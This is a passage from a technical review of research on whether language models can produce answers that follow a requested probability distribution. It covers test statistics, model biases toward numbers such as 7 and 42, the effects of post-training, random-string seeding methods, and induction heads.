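None of the four measures depends on the order of the answers, so a batch that repeats seven "heads" and three "tails" scores zero on all of them.

### Sampling noise

Even a model that answers "heads" with probability 0.7 rarely produces exactly 70 "heads" in 100 calls. The standard deviation of the observed share is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / n, where n is the number of calls, so halving it takes four times as many calls. It is 4.6 percentage points at 100 calls and 1.4 at 1,000. About 95% of the time, the model's share of "heads" would fall between roughly 61% and 79% at 100 calls, and between 67% and 73% at 1,000.

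Even a perfect sampler's distance is above zero on average, because its draws differ from the target by chance. Misaki and Akiba measured this distance by running a pseudo-random number generator through the same test, with ten sets of 100 draws. Its average total variation distance was 0.040 on the 70/30 choice and 0.128 on a choice among nine options. More options leave more room for chance differences, so a score of 0.128 is about what a perfect sampler would average on the nine-way task, but it is poor on the two-way task.

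### Pass rates and distances

For a given split, distance stays the same as the number of calls grows, but chi-square grows in proportion to it. With a 70/30 target and a 1% threshold, an 80/20 split passes the test at 100 calls, with a chi-square of 4.8, and fails at 1,000, with 47.6. The smallest error the test rejects is about 12 percentage points at 100 calls, 3.7 at 1,000 and 1.2 at 10,000. With enough calls, the test will reject a model whose error is too small to matter in practice.

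A test with a small sample can miss a real error. With 100 calls, a model that answers "heads" 75% of the time would pass more than nine times in ten. A pass means only that the test found no clear error with that number of calls.

Zhao and colleagues chose a significance threshold of 1% instead of 5% because, with 1,000 samples, even small deviations are statistically significant. On a 70/30 target, this raises the smallest error that the test rejects only modestly, from about 2.8 percentage points to 3.7. They also reported Wasserstein distances, which show whether a failed test reflects a small error or a large one. Changing the threshold did not affect pass rates under independent calls, but some batch results were close enough to the threshold to change. The batch pass rate of Moonshot's Kimi K2 model was 13% at a 5% threshold and 33% at 0.5%.

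A small distance on a single target can also be luck, since a model whose default output distribution is already near 70/30 would pass a 70/30 test without using the instruction. Jang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant had a distance of only 0.02 on a 70/30 target but 0.41 on a fair coin, so its good score on the first target did not show that it could control its output distribution in general.

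Testers can check whether a model is using the instruction by changing the target probabilities while keeping the answer options the same. When Jang and colleagues swapped the probabilities of A and B, GPT-4o switched from always answering A to always answering B. It was using the instruction, but only to choose which single answer to give.

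## How well models produce a specified distribution when they answer directly

When asked for one sample per call, most models give a few answers far too often, even if the prompt states the probabilities. GPT-4o is an extreme case because it always gives the more likely answer. None of the tests below provided a source of random numbers, although some allowed the model to reason before answering.

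### Eleven models and fifteen distributions

In January 2026, Zhao and colleagues published one of the broadest tests, comparing batches of 1,000 samples with 1,000 independent calls. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 15 distributions. These ranged from a 70/30 choice to heavy-tailed distributions such as the Cauchy, which occasionally produces enormous values.

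In batch generation, GPT-4o passed the most distributions, six of the 15 (40%). Kimi K2 passed three. Of the other models, three passed two each, three passed one each and three passed none. The median was one distribution (7%).

With independent calls, 10 of the 11 models failed on every target. Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model, passed only the 70/30 choice. The test had no other two-way target, so the model may just have had a default near 70/30, like the small Llama assistant that scored well on 70/30 and badly on a fair coin.

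Most of these failures were large. A model that always answered 0 would have a Wasserstein distance of 0.80 from the standard normal distribution. With independent calls, Qwen3-32B scored 0.82 and Llama 4 Scout 0.83, while GPT-4o scored best, at 0.27. For the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, always answering 0.5 would give a distance of 0.25. Three models did worse, and the other eight scored between 0.15 and 0.20.

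Zhao and colleagues also report that models do worse as the distributions become more complex, but the evidence for this is weaker. In batches, GPT-4o passed on all three of the simplest distributions, none of the four in the middle group and three of the eight most complex. The average Wasserstein distance rises from group to group, but it would be larger for widely spread distributions anyway.

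### Quiz answers and coat colours

The same problem appears in ordinary writing tasks. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions each, one per call, and to spread the correct answers evenly over positions A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, put 54.6% of correct answers at C and 4.5% at A. GPT-4o put 46.8% at B and 5.5% at D. All six models failed the chi-square test.

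This is harder than flipping a coin because no single token determines the correct answer's position. The model writes option A first, so it has to make A correct in a quarter of the questions. If A is wrong, B has to be correct a third of the time, and if both are wrong, C has to be correct half the time.

The instruction was also a little odd, since it asked for an even spread in a call that produced only one question. A model could have satisfied it by choosing a position at random each time, but it might have read the instruction as a remark about a larger set of questions. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini models also favoured C when writing questions about probability theory. Their prompt didn't ask for an even spread, so the result reflects the models' defaults and is weak evidence of how well they can control their output.

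In another test, Zhao and colleagues asked models to describe a person in a coat and specified the probabilities for gender, ethnicity, height and coat colour. Seven colours were supposed to be equally likely, but Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green. GPT-OSS-120B made 21% of the people men, against a target of 49.5%.

Asking for one attribute at a time mostly didn't help. When gender was the only attribute, GPT-OSS-120B's share of men fell to 0.2%, and three of the other four models also moved further from the target. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved to 51.9% men, the only pass in 20 single-attribute tests.

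### Favourite numbers and favourite positions

Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of the calls. When the range was 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of the calls. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of the calls. Assistants from five other model families each favoured one number too (73, 47, 53, 42 and 1).

Gu and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found similar preferences in April 2026 using 1,024 independent calls per test. The Qwen3 and Gemini models they tested often favoured 7, 42 or the middle of the range. The problem persisted in larger and newer models. A chi-square test rejected a uniform distribution over the digits 0 to 9 for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

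Most of these models reasoned before answering. In the published examples, they typically defined the distribution correctly, mentioned that a random number generator would work, and then picked a number. In one run, however, Qwen3-14B chose a letter by squaring 1234, taking digits from the middle of the result and converting them to "m". This resembles a real method for generating pseudo-random numbers, but starting from 1234 would give "m" every time. Reasoning may still help a little, since Qwen3-8B without reasoning gave only 42 when sampling from 1 to 100.

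Some preferences depend on the order of the options. When Gu and colleagues listed "left, right, up, down, fire", the favourite was "up". When they changed the order to "up, down, left, right, fire", the favourites were "left" and "right". The third option was a favourite in both lists, and C is also the third option in a quiz. But GPT-4o prefers B, so not every model favours the third position.

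A program could shuffle the options before each call. A model whose only bias was to always choose the third option would then pick every option equally often, though the randomness would come from the program. Jang and colleagues shuffled the options and varied the wording in simulated surveys, where the model answers as different imaginary people. This reduced the distance from real survey results by 21%.

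### Why temperature does not fix it

Gu and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 2 and various rules for discarding unlikely tokens. The uniform samples failed at every setting. The best result for the normal distribution, at temperature 1.8, had a p-value of 0.00000007, meaning that a correct sampler would almost never produce samples that far off. No samples passed at temperatures up to 10 either, and the models answered in the wrong format more and more often.

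Temperature divides every gap between logits by the same number, so it can't adjust one gap separately. Reducing GPT-4o's gap of 14.75 on the 70/30 task to 0.85 would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's service allows at most 2.

Even if the service allowed a temperature of 17, the answers would be useless because the decoder would almost never draw "heads" or "tails". Suppose that 100,000 other tokens have logits 30 below that of the most likely token. At temperature 1, their combined probability is about one in 100 million. At temperature 17, each has about 17% of the most likely token's probability, so their combined probability is about 17,000 times as large as that token's.

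Most of the bias is already in the model's probabilities before the decoder removes unlikely tokens. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability that models give to each whole number in a range. The calculation included the probability of stopping after the number, so that answers such as "17" weren't counted as "1". At temperature 1, a top-p threshold of 0.95 raised the total variation distance from uniform by a median of only 0.035.

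### Earlier samples in the prompt

Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the digits 0 to 9 in reasonably even numbers when the prompt listed its earlier values, but Gu and colleagues found that listing them did not fix sampling from a normal distribution. Qwen3-32B did poorly even on the digits.

When shown only the most recent value, Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to alternate between 7 and low digits, mainly 1 and 2. In one example, it reasoned that the previous value was irrelevant to an independent draw. Its choices overall still depended heavily on the previous value, so its stated reasoning was a poor guide to how it chose.

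A long list of outputs can match a target distribution overall even when the model chooses each item with little randomness. In one task, the number 4 had a target probability of 0.2 and the other eight numbers had 0.1 each. *D-Models and E-Models* reports that DeepSeek-V3's final shares were off by an average of 1.1 percentage points per number, while its token probabilities at individual steps were off by 18.2 points. The model gave most of the probability to one number at each step, but that number kept changing.

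The researchers found almost no correlation between how underrepresented a number was and the next change in its probability. This is evidence against the explanation that the model raises the probability of whichever number has appeared too rarely. They suggest that the model instead follows a plan for the whole list, but they have not tested this.

Mistral Small is also an assistant, but its probabilities at individual steps were off by only 4.8 points on the same task. So post-training doesn't necessarily prevent a model from giving several numbers suitable probabilities, at least when it is writing a list.

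### A patrol that an attacker can predict

Uneven choices matter more when someone can exploit them. Gu and colleagues gave models the role of a security agent that inspects one of four servers, A to D, on each request. An attacker who has observed the agent's past choices then attacks one server, and succeeds unless the agent is inspecting it.

The attacker's best choice is the server that the agent inspects least often, so:

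attacker's success rate = 1 − the smallest of the four inspection probabilities

The probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest can be at most 1/4. It reaches 1/4 only when the agent inspects every server equally often, which limits the attacker to a 75% success rate. The models didn't have to derive this strategy, because the prompt specified an equal probability for each server.

Over 1,024 independent calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected A in 0.2% of calls, B in 29.7%, C in 70.0% and D in 0.1%. An attacker who always chose D would succeed 99.9% of the time. The figure was also 99.9% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and it was 96.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Against a patrol that inspected all four equally often, the attacker would succeed about 75% of the time.

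These success rates were calculated without a real attacker. They slightly favour the attacker, who is assumed to pick the lowest of four counts after seeing the whole sample, so even a perfectly uniform agent would appear to allow a success rate of about 77% over 1,024 calls. This error is small compared with the gap between 77% and 99.9%.

Inspecting the servers equally often would not be enough to protect them. If the agent inspected A, B, C and D in a repeating order, like the digits in Gemini 2.5 Pro's batches, an attacker who noticed the pattern would succeed every time.

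### Base models and their post-trained versions

Gu and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions, using the probabilities the models gave each digit when asked for a random digit from 0 to 9 without reasoning. The distances in this table are calculated from those published probabilities.

| Model | Most likely digit | Least likely digit | Total variation distance from uniform |
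|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, base | 13.6% | 5.7% | 0.11 |
| OLMo 3 7B, post-trained | 69.4% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 13.5% | 5.0% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 66.2% | below 0.01% | 0.77 |

Post-training moved the answers further from a uniform distribution in all 15 pairs of models that Ansari could compare. For numbers from 1 to 30, it raised a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model's distance from uniform from 0.135 to 0.966, with practically all the probability on 17. Base models picked round numbers such as 10 and 20 about as often as they should, but post-trained models almost never picked them. Base models already picked numbers at the two ends of the range too rarely, and post-training made those answers almost disappear.

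Ansari gave the base models two worked examples so that they would continue with a number, but gave the assistants none. The examples might have helped the base models, but probably not enough to explain the gap. When Jang and colleagues added examples to GPT-4o's prompt, its average distance on five tasks fell only from 0.52 to 0.50.

Human text does not seem to be the only obstacle, because base models are purer predictors of that text than assistants are, yet they favoured 7 much less. Both base models in the table gave 7 a probability of less than 12%, compared with GPT-4o's 97% for a number from 1 to 10. Assistants also favour particular numbers much more strongly than people do. Ansari cites psychological studies in which 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a digit from 0 to 9, although the wording and range were slightly different from those used with GPT-4o.

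But base models could come close to uniform without following the instruction, because a model that is unsure which number comes next will spread its probability widely. Jang and colleagues also tested base models on other targets, which helps to separate the two explanations. The second and third columns below show the exact scores of two simple strategies, and the others show measured distances over 200 calls.

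| Target | Even split | Always the most likely answer | Llama base | Llama assistant | Mistral base | Mistral assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal options | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Fair coin | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 70/30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 40/10/0/10/40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 50/20/10/10/10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
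| Average | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

A model that ignored every instruction and split its answers evenly would average 0.18, or about 0.20 after allowing for sampling noise. The base models from Llama, Mistral and Qwen averaged 0.19, 0.20 and 0.20, so their averages are no evidence that they can control their outputs. They scored better than an even split would on the 70/30 task, either because they used the instruction or because they happened to give the first option more often.

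The Qwen assistant averaged 0.54, and its score on each of the five targets matched that of a model that always gives the single most likely answer. The base models spread their answers in a way that depended little on the stated probabilities. Post-training seems to have replaced this failure with another, in which many assistants use the probabilities to find the favoured answer and then give it far too often.

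Imitation could still explain part of the base models' failure, since people's single answers provide little training in matching a skewed distribution, but it can't explain why the assistants' answers are so much more concentrated than the base models'.

### Possible causes

Jang and colleagues found further evidence that post-training increases the distance when they tested OLMo 2 after each stage of its training. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after direct preference optimisation and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. More training doesn't always increase the distance. A version of Qwen2.5 with extensive further pretraining, much of it on code, scored 0.168, slightly better than the original base model at 0.203.

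They also took the difference in parameters between the base model and the assistant and added varying amounts of it to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose from 0.198 with none of the difference added to 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. The prompt stayed the same, so the extra error must have come from the changed parameters.

Reinforcement learning could produce this effect from a small preference in the reward model. Under the formula that balances reward against the KL penalty, equally rewarded answers keep their original odds relative to each other. But if the reward model scores 42 higher than another number by 0.1, and β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.02, the odds of 42 over that number grow by a factor of exp(5), or about 148. This is only a possible mechanism, because nobody has shown that reward models prefer 42.

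Reinforcement learning can't be the only cause, because OLMo 2 had already become worse during supervised fine-tuning. The Mistral assistant was also worse than its base model, and public descriptions of its training mention only supervised fine-tuning. Perhaps the example answers in such training are too uniform. Baldelli and colleagues' success with varied random draws suggests the choice of examples matters.

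Gu and colleagues suggest that models prefer 7 and 42 because these numbers are common in the training text. This may help explain which numbers become favourites, but the base models learned from the same text and spread their answers much more evenly. Ansari also found that post-training does not give every model the same favourite. The probability of 17 rose in 10 of the 15 pairs and fell in the other 5.

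Models' randomness may also be limited before anyone asks for a particular distribution. In *The Randomness Floor*, Hryszko (2026) measured how far models' token probabilities were from uniform over the whole vocabulary, on a scale from 0 to 1. Three large models scored about 0.30 even when the prompt was empty or meaningless. Hryszko concludes that most of this deviation comes from the learned parameters.

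That finding doesn't explain the failures on coin flips or digits, because even a perfect coin flip is highly concentrated over the vocabulary. It puts all the probability on two tokens, which would score 0.94 on this scale with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. The three models were also post-trained, so their results can't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

Lack of knowledge is a less likely cause. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the problem to execution, since models can describe distributions they can't sample from. In Jang and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o, eight prompts that asked for a single sample all gave average distances of 0.43 or more. Two prompts that asked it to describe the distribution, either as a list of examples or as probabilities, gave 0.03.

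In the test with described probabilities, the prompt stated the numbers, so GPT-4o could do well by copying them. A test on real opinion surveys is more informative because the model had to estimate the answers itself. Its direct estimates had an average distance of 0.22 from the survey results, compared with 0.46 when it answered as 100 different people, one at a time.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models lack an internal sampler, but a model that answers immediately doesn't need one because the decoder does the sampling. Base models show that a network can assign roughly equal probabilities to ten digits, but they don't show that it can produce whatever split a user requests.

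Most of the comparisons between base models and assistants used open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so post-training may affect the largest models differently. Gemini 3.5 Flash is the newest model in any of these tests. A search found no comparable results for models released since mid-2026, so it is uncertain whether they have the same problem.

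## Reaching a specified distribution by reasoning from a random string

A model that can't give "heads" a probability of 0.7 directly may still be able to answer "heads" in about 70% of calls. To do this, it writes a random-looking string and then calculates its answer from the string. Misaki and Akiba introduced this method, String Seed of Thought, in October 2025. It needs only a different prompt, not tools or extra training.

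### From a string to an answer

The prompt tells the model to write a complex, unpredictable string and to base every random decision on it, using all of its characters. The prompt doesn't specify a calculation, so the model has to come up with one.

The simplest calculation uses the fact that every character has a numerical code in ASCII, a standard for storing text. Suppose the model has to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time:

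1. The model writes the string "k7Q".
2. The codes of its characters are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243.
3. Dividing 243 by 10 leaves a remainder of 3.
4. Remainders 0 to 6 mean A and 7 to 9 mean B, so the model answers A.

With "k7U" instead, the sum would be 247 and the answer would be B. Seven of the ten remainders lead to A, so the model answers A 70% of the time if all ten remainders are equally likely.

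Models usually write longer strings. In one published example, DeepSeek-R1 had to simulate a fair coin flip. It wrote a 32-character string, counted 13 characters with odd character codes, concluded that the sum of the codes was odd, and answered "tails".

For uneven targets, DeepSeek-R1 often chose a more elaborate calculation, a rolling hash. In an example with a 30% target for "heads", it took each character of the string in turn, multiplied its running total by 256, added the character's code and kept the remainder on division by 100. It ended with 29, which is below 30, so it answered "heads". A rolling hash depends on the order of the characters, unlike a sum of their codes, which is the same for "k7Q" and "Q7k".

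The randomness comes from the decoder, which draws the string token by token. At temperature 0, independent calls would normally produce the same string and therefore the same answer. Misaki and Akiba found that a model at temperature 0 wrote more complex strings when it reasoned for longer, but the calls were not independent, because they listed its earlier strings in the prompt and asked for a new one. Greater complexity also doesn't show that strings vary between runs, since a model could write the same complex string every time.

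### Why imperfect randomness can be enough

The draws in a random string can have quite uneven probabilities without distorting the final distribution much, because the string contains many of them, whereas a direct answer depends on a single draw that must have exactly the right probabilities.

Suppose a model must simulate a fair coin flip by writing a string and checking whether the sum of the string's character codes is odd, and each character independently has a 90% chance of having an odd code. With one character, the sum is odd 90% of the time. With two, it is odd only when exactly one code is odd, which happens 18% of the time. The probability of an odd sum is 75.6% with three characters, 44.6% with ten and 49.96% with 32.

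Adding an odd code switches the sum between odd and even, while adding an even code doesn't. The new probability of an odd sum is therefore a weighted average of the old probabilities of odd and even sums, so it is closer to 50%. In this example, each character reduces the gap from 50% by a fifth. The same averaging happens with ten remainders, because each new character shifts the remainder by an unpredictable amount, wrapping from 9 back to 0.

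Misaki and Akiba prove a limit on the remaining error. If M is the number of possible remainders and n is the number of characters, then:

distance from uniform ≤ ½ × √(M − 1) × 2d₁ × 2d₂ × … × 2dₙ

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between character i's remainder and a uniform choice among the M remainders. The theorem assumes the characters are independent. The limit shrinks as the string grows if dᵢ is below ½ for most characters. In the coin example, M is 2 and every dᵢ is 0.4, so the limit is ½ × 0.8ⁿ, which is exactly the gap from 50%. Observed frequencies also contain sampling noise, which the full theorem covers with a separate term.

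This simple version applies when M is prime. For M = 10, a more general version also considers remainders on division by 2 and 5. For example, if a model used only characters with even codes, the sum would be even however long the string was. The remainder would then be 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, and four of these five lead to A, so the model would answer A about 80% of the time instead of 70%.

Characters written by a language model aren't fully independent, since each depends on the text before it. Misaki and Akiba examined 5,000 DeepSeek-R1 strings averaging 45 characters. They compared the remainders of characters up to three places apart and found the pairs were within a total variation distance of 0.065 of independence. This supports the independence assumption for nearby characters but doesn't rule out longer patterns.

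A second theorem allows characters to depend on earlier ones. It requires every possible character to have some minimum probability at each position, and it assumes the calculation is picked at random from a suitable family of hash functions. Either condition may fail in practice, because a decoder that discards unlikely tokens can reduce a character's probability to zero, and a model chooses its own calculation instead of drawing one at random. The theorems explain why the method can work, but how well a particular model carries it out has to be measured by experiment.

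### Results for five models

The table gives Jensen-Shannon divergences in thousandths, first without and then with the random string. Lower is better. The models could reason before answering in both conditions, and each score is an average over ten sets of 100 calls.

| Model | Fair coin | 70/30 | Three equal options | 70/20/10 | Nine options, one at 36% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.97 → 2.91 | 111.45 → 3.54 | 136.03 → 15.33 | 117.28 → 15.65 | 297.33 → 44.90 |
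| GPT-4o | 15.56 → 4.41 | 117.28 → 9.59 | 60.55 → 7.09 | 113.06 → 9.75 | 290.25 → 34.15 |
| o4-mini-high | 3.30 → 0.94 | 86.12 → 13.13 | 67.14 → 10.34 | 115.53 → 17.35 | 61.60 → 18.67 |
| QwQ-32B | 2.43 → 3.39 | 109.51 → 2.47 | 104.64 → 1.82 | 108.73 → 1.30 | 260.59 → 11.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.09 → 3.03 | 69.58 → 1.51 | 106.30 → 4.98 | 49.53 → 4.30 | 138.21 → 18.06 |
| Random number generator | 1.85 | 1.93 | 3.36 | 2.85 | 13.72 |

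The string improved 24 of the 25 scores. DeepSeek-R1's score on the 70/30 choice fell from 69.58 to 1.51. Without the string, the model gave the more likely answer in about 96% of calls. With the string, its average total variation distance was 0.043, almost the same as the generator's 0.040. A few scores in the table are better than the generator's, but chance can explain this.

Misaki and Akiba say the method approaches the performance of a random number generator. That description is fair for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, but GPT-4o and o4-mini-high still had distances of 0.108 and 0.131 on the 70/30 choice, about three times what chance alone produces.

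The exception was QwQ-32B on the fair coin, where the score rose from 2.43 to 3.39. The increase is small compared with the variation between sets of calls, so it could be chance. The strings did have a weakness, however, since 947 of 1,000 sampled responses had a string that began with "7". In 50 of the responses, the model used only the first character to decide. The string began with "7" in 45 of these, and the results were 43 "tails" and 2 "heads", which raised the overall share of "tails" by about two percentage points. The other responses were close to an even split, even though most of their strings also began with "7".

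The string's length also matters. On the nine-way choice, DeepSeek-R1 had a distance of 0.458 without a string and 0.446 with eight characters, so a short string barely helped. The distance fell to 0.141 with 24 characters, then rose to 0.264 when the requested length was 128. Misaki and Akiba suggest that longer strings lead to more arithmetic errors.

Small models sometimes did worse with the method. Qwen3-1.7B's score on the fair coin worsened from 20.82 to 106.70, although its score on the 70/30 choice improved. A model has to find a suitable calculation and carry it out well enough, and both are harder for small models.

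Misaki and Akiba also tested the method in rock-paper-scissors against ten programs that look for patterns in an opponent's moves. The programs could use the full history of each 100-game match, but the language model had no record of it. A player who picks each move at random with equal probability has an expected score of zero against any opponent. The model averaged close to zero when it used a random string, and scored lower when told to randomise without one.

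### Supplied random numbers and simulated generators

The method requires a model to produce enough randomness and convert it into the right answer. Gu and colleagues tested the conversion separately by putting a fresh random number between 0 and 1 in each prompt.

In one example, Qwen3-32B had to choose among seven equally likely colours using the number 0.639. It multiplied 0.639 by 7 to get about 4.48, kept the whole part, 4, and counted from 0 to select purple, the fifth colour in the list. For a normal distribution, the model used the number as a share of the total probability and found the value with that share below it.

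This worked only if the model was large enough. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed a test of whether they produced each digit equally often, and those with at least 8 billion also passed a test for a normal distribution. All the models that passed the digit test had the same p-value, 0.23, as one would expect if they correctly converted the same random numbers. Gemini 3.0 Pro could also sample from a mixture of two normal distributions this way.

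Gu and colleagues then gave models the code of a pseudo-random number generator and a starting number, called a seed, and told them to work out the output without running the code. Such a generator repeatedly applies a fixed calculation to its current number, so the same seed always gives the same output. For random digits, Qwen3-1.7B was correct 21.3% of the time, Qwen3-4B 92.6%, Qwen3-8B 97.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3%.

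The simulation failed when the code generated normally distributed numbers. That code needed two random numbers for each sample, and by the second one the generator's internal number had become so large that the models made mistakes when multiplying it. Conversion was more reliable for the normal distribution because the prompt already supplied the random number, but Gu and colleagues warn that more complex conversions may also fail.

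The bias also returned when the models had to pick their own seeds, because they favoured particular seeds. A generator can't remove this bias, since it only transforms the randomness in its seed. If a model picks 42 in half its calls, the generator gives the same output in at least half of them. A long string can work better than a single number because it contains many more draws.

Outputs were heavily repetitive even when Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python. The code usually set no seed, so the repetition may have come from the environment starting with the same seed each time. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed helped, though Gemini 2.5 models didn't always follow this instruction.

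### Repeated strings and a second seed

Strings that models write can repeat each other much more than random strings would. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, a paper from August 2026, reports that Qwen3.5-27B began strings with "K7mP9xQ2" in multiple separate calls. Similarly, all three full DeepSeek-R1 strings that Misaki and Akiba print as examples contain "!p".

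The researchers also collected 1,000 strings of 16 characters from each of six models. None used the 95 printable characters equally often. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 94 of them, but Kimi-K2.5 used only 29. The paper concludes that a single string is an unreliable source of randomness.

The sum's remainder can be close to uniform even when the characters aren't, so uneven characters alone don't justify that conclusion. A repeated opening adds the same amount to every sum, so the remainder can still be close to uniform if the rest of the string varies enough. The problem is more serious when too little of the string varies or when the model uses only the repeated part.

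The proposed remedy, Dual-Seed Comparison, uses two strings of 16 characters. The model shuffles each string and compares the two position by position, writing 1 if the first string's character has the higher code and 0 otherwise. It then reads the 16 digits as a binary number, divides by 65,536 to get a number between 0 and 1, and converts that number into a sample from the target distribution.

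In a four-character version, suppose the shuffled strings are "k7Qd" and "B9Xa". The codes are 107, 55, 81 and 100 for the first, and 66, 57, 88 and 97 for the second. The comparisons give 1, 0, 0 and 1. In binary, 1001 is 9, and 9 divided by 16 is 0.5625. On a 70/30 task, this is below 0.7, so the answer is A.

If both characters in a comparison come independently from the same distribution, either one is equally likely to have the higher code, whatever characters the model prefers. Only ties cause a bias, since they count as 0:

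probability of 1 = (1 − probability of a tie) / 2

With a 5% chance of a tie, the probability of 1 is 47.5%. But the model writes the second string with the first in its context, so the two may not be independent. Repetition across calls also remains a problem, because the same two strings would always give the same result.

Shuffling reduces the effect of repeated openings. The first comparison decides whether the final number falls in the upper or lower half of the range, so strings that open the same way can put too many samples in one half. For samples meant to be uniform between 0 and 1, shuffling reduced Claude Opus 4.6's Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the sampled and target cumulative curves, from 0.342 to 0.137. Replacing the model's strings with program-generated ones reduced it further to 0.055, below the value of about 0.096 that a correct sampler would exceed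 in 5% of tests of this size. Most of the error left after shuffling therefore came from the model's strings.

The researchers compared the new method, Dual-Seed Comparison, with String Seed of Thought on five models and five continuous distributions. The new method had the smallest gap in 24 of the 25 cases. The tests somewhat disadvantaged String Seed of Thought because they limited strings to 16 characters and used continuous distributions, whereas that method was designed mainly for choices between options. In Misaki and Akiba's own tests, String Seed of Thought reduced DeepSeek-R1's gap by only about 15% for a uniform distribution and 16% for a normal one.

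Using a second string also gave better results in a test with four options. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B the medical quiz task from Zhao and colleagues, with a target of 25% of the correct answers at each position. With String Seed of Thought, 37.6% of the correct answers were at C and 14.9% at A. With a simplified version of Dual-Seed Comparison, without shuffling, each position had between 24.1% and 26.2%. This result is better evidence of a practical advantage, although it comes from one fairly small model.

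The method can work without accurate calculation. MiniMax-M2.5 made at least one mistake in more than three-quarters of its sets of 16 comparisons, but its final samples from most distributions were about as close to the target as those calculated from its comparison digits. Errors in individual answers do little harm to the overall distribution if they don't favour particular answers. A final distribution close to the target therefore doesn't show that the model followed its stated procedure correctly.

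### What the model needs to know about its own probabilities

To produce a requested split, such as 70/30, from a random string, a model has to assign the right share of possible results to each answer and calculate a result from the string. That result determines the answer, so the model doesn't need an estimate of how often it outputs "heads" by default, and it doesn't have to produce a probability of 0.7 at the final step.

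The model also doesn't need information about its temperature, as it would to produce a 70/30 split by answering directly, because the rule that maps remainders to answers stays the same at every temperature. The temperature still affects how much the strings vary.

The strings have to vary enough, but the model doesn't need information about how much they vary. Information about its habits could help it choose a better calculation. For example, if QwQ-32B were told that its strings nearly always begin with "7", it could avoid relying on the first character. But an instruction to use the whole string gives the same protection without any information about the model.

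The method also makes the task easier to pass by imitation. Training text can contain examples of people writing random-looking strings, adding numbers and applying a rule to the result. A model that imitated people who did this correctly could match the target, even if they wrote uneven strings and knew nothing about the model. Success is therefore weak evidence that a model uses information about itself when the prompt tells it to use this method. The evidence would be stronger if the model chose the method without being told to, because it had information that its direct answers were biased.

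## Breaking a pattern or a familiar phrase on instruction

Breaking a pattern requires the same kind of answer on every run, so a model doesn't need a source of randomness to do it. The model has to write something that the preceding text makes unlikely, such as a second A in a row after A and B have alternated. This goes against models' strong tendency to continue patterns, a tendency whose mechanism researchers have partly worked out.

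### Induction heads

A language model moves information from one position in the text to another through components called attention heads. At each position, a head assigns weights to the earlier positions and copies information mainly from those with the highest weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", two heads in different layers of the network work together:

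1. In an earlier layer, one head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "sat" then holds a record that "cat" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head starts from the last token, "cat", and searches the earlier positions for a record of "cat". It finds one at "sat".
3. The induction head copies "sat" from that position to the output, which raises the logit of "sat".

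If the decoder samples "sat", the same steps raise the logit of "on", so the model tends to repeat the whole sentence. One-layer models have no induction heads, because the search depends on records that an earlier layer made.

Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads using a sequence of random tokens that repeats. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time, and raise that token's logit. Since the tokens are random, the model can't have learned the sequence in training, so induction heads can continue patterns that appear nowhere in the training text.

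An alternating sequence needs a slightly longer match. If letters and commas are separate tokens, "A, B, A, B, A," ends in a comma, and both letters have followed earlier commas. But B followed "A," both earlier times, so a head that matches the last two tokens will raise the logit of B. This process doesn't depend on an instruction at the top of the prompt, so the instruction has to work through other parts of the network, either by suppressing these heads or by outweighing them.

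The evidence that induction heads cause this behaviour is strongest for small models. Olsson and colleagues found that disabling the heads made these models much worse at using earlier text to predict later text. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational. The heads formed early in training, just as this ability suddenly improved.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds causal evidence for somewhat larger models. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted synthetic sequences no better than chance when their induction heads were disabled. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

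Olsson and colleagues also suggested that induction heads account for most of what models learn from a prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) disputes this, with experiments indicating that learning a task from worked examples depends more on function-vector heads, which represent the task the examples share. The dispute matters less for an alternating sequence, which a model can continue by literal copying.

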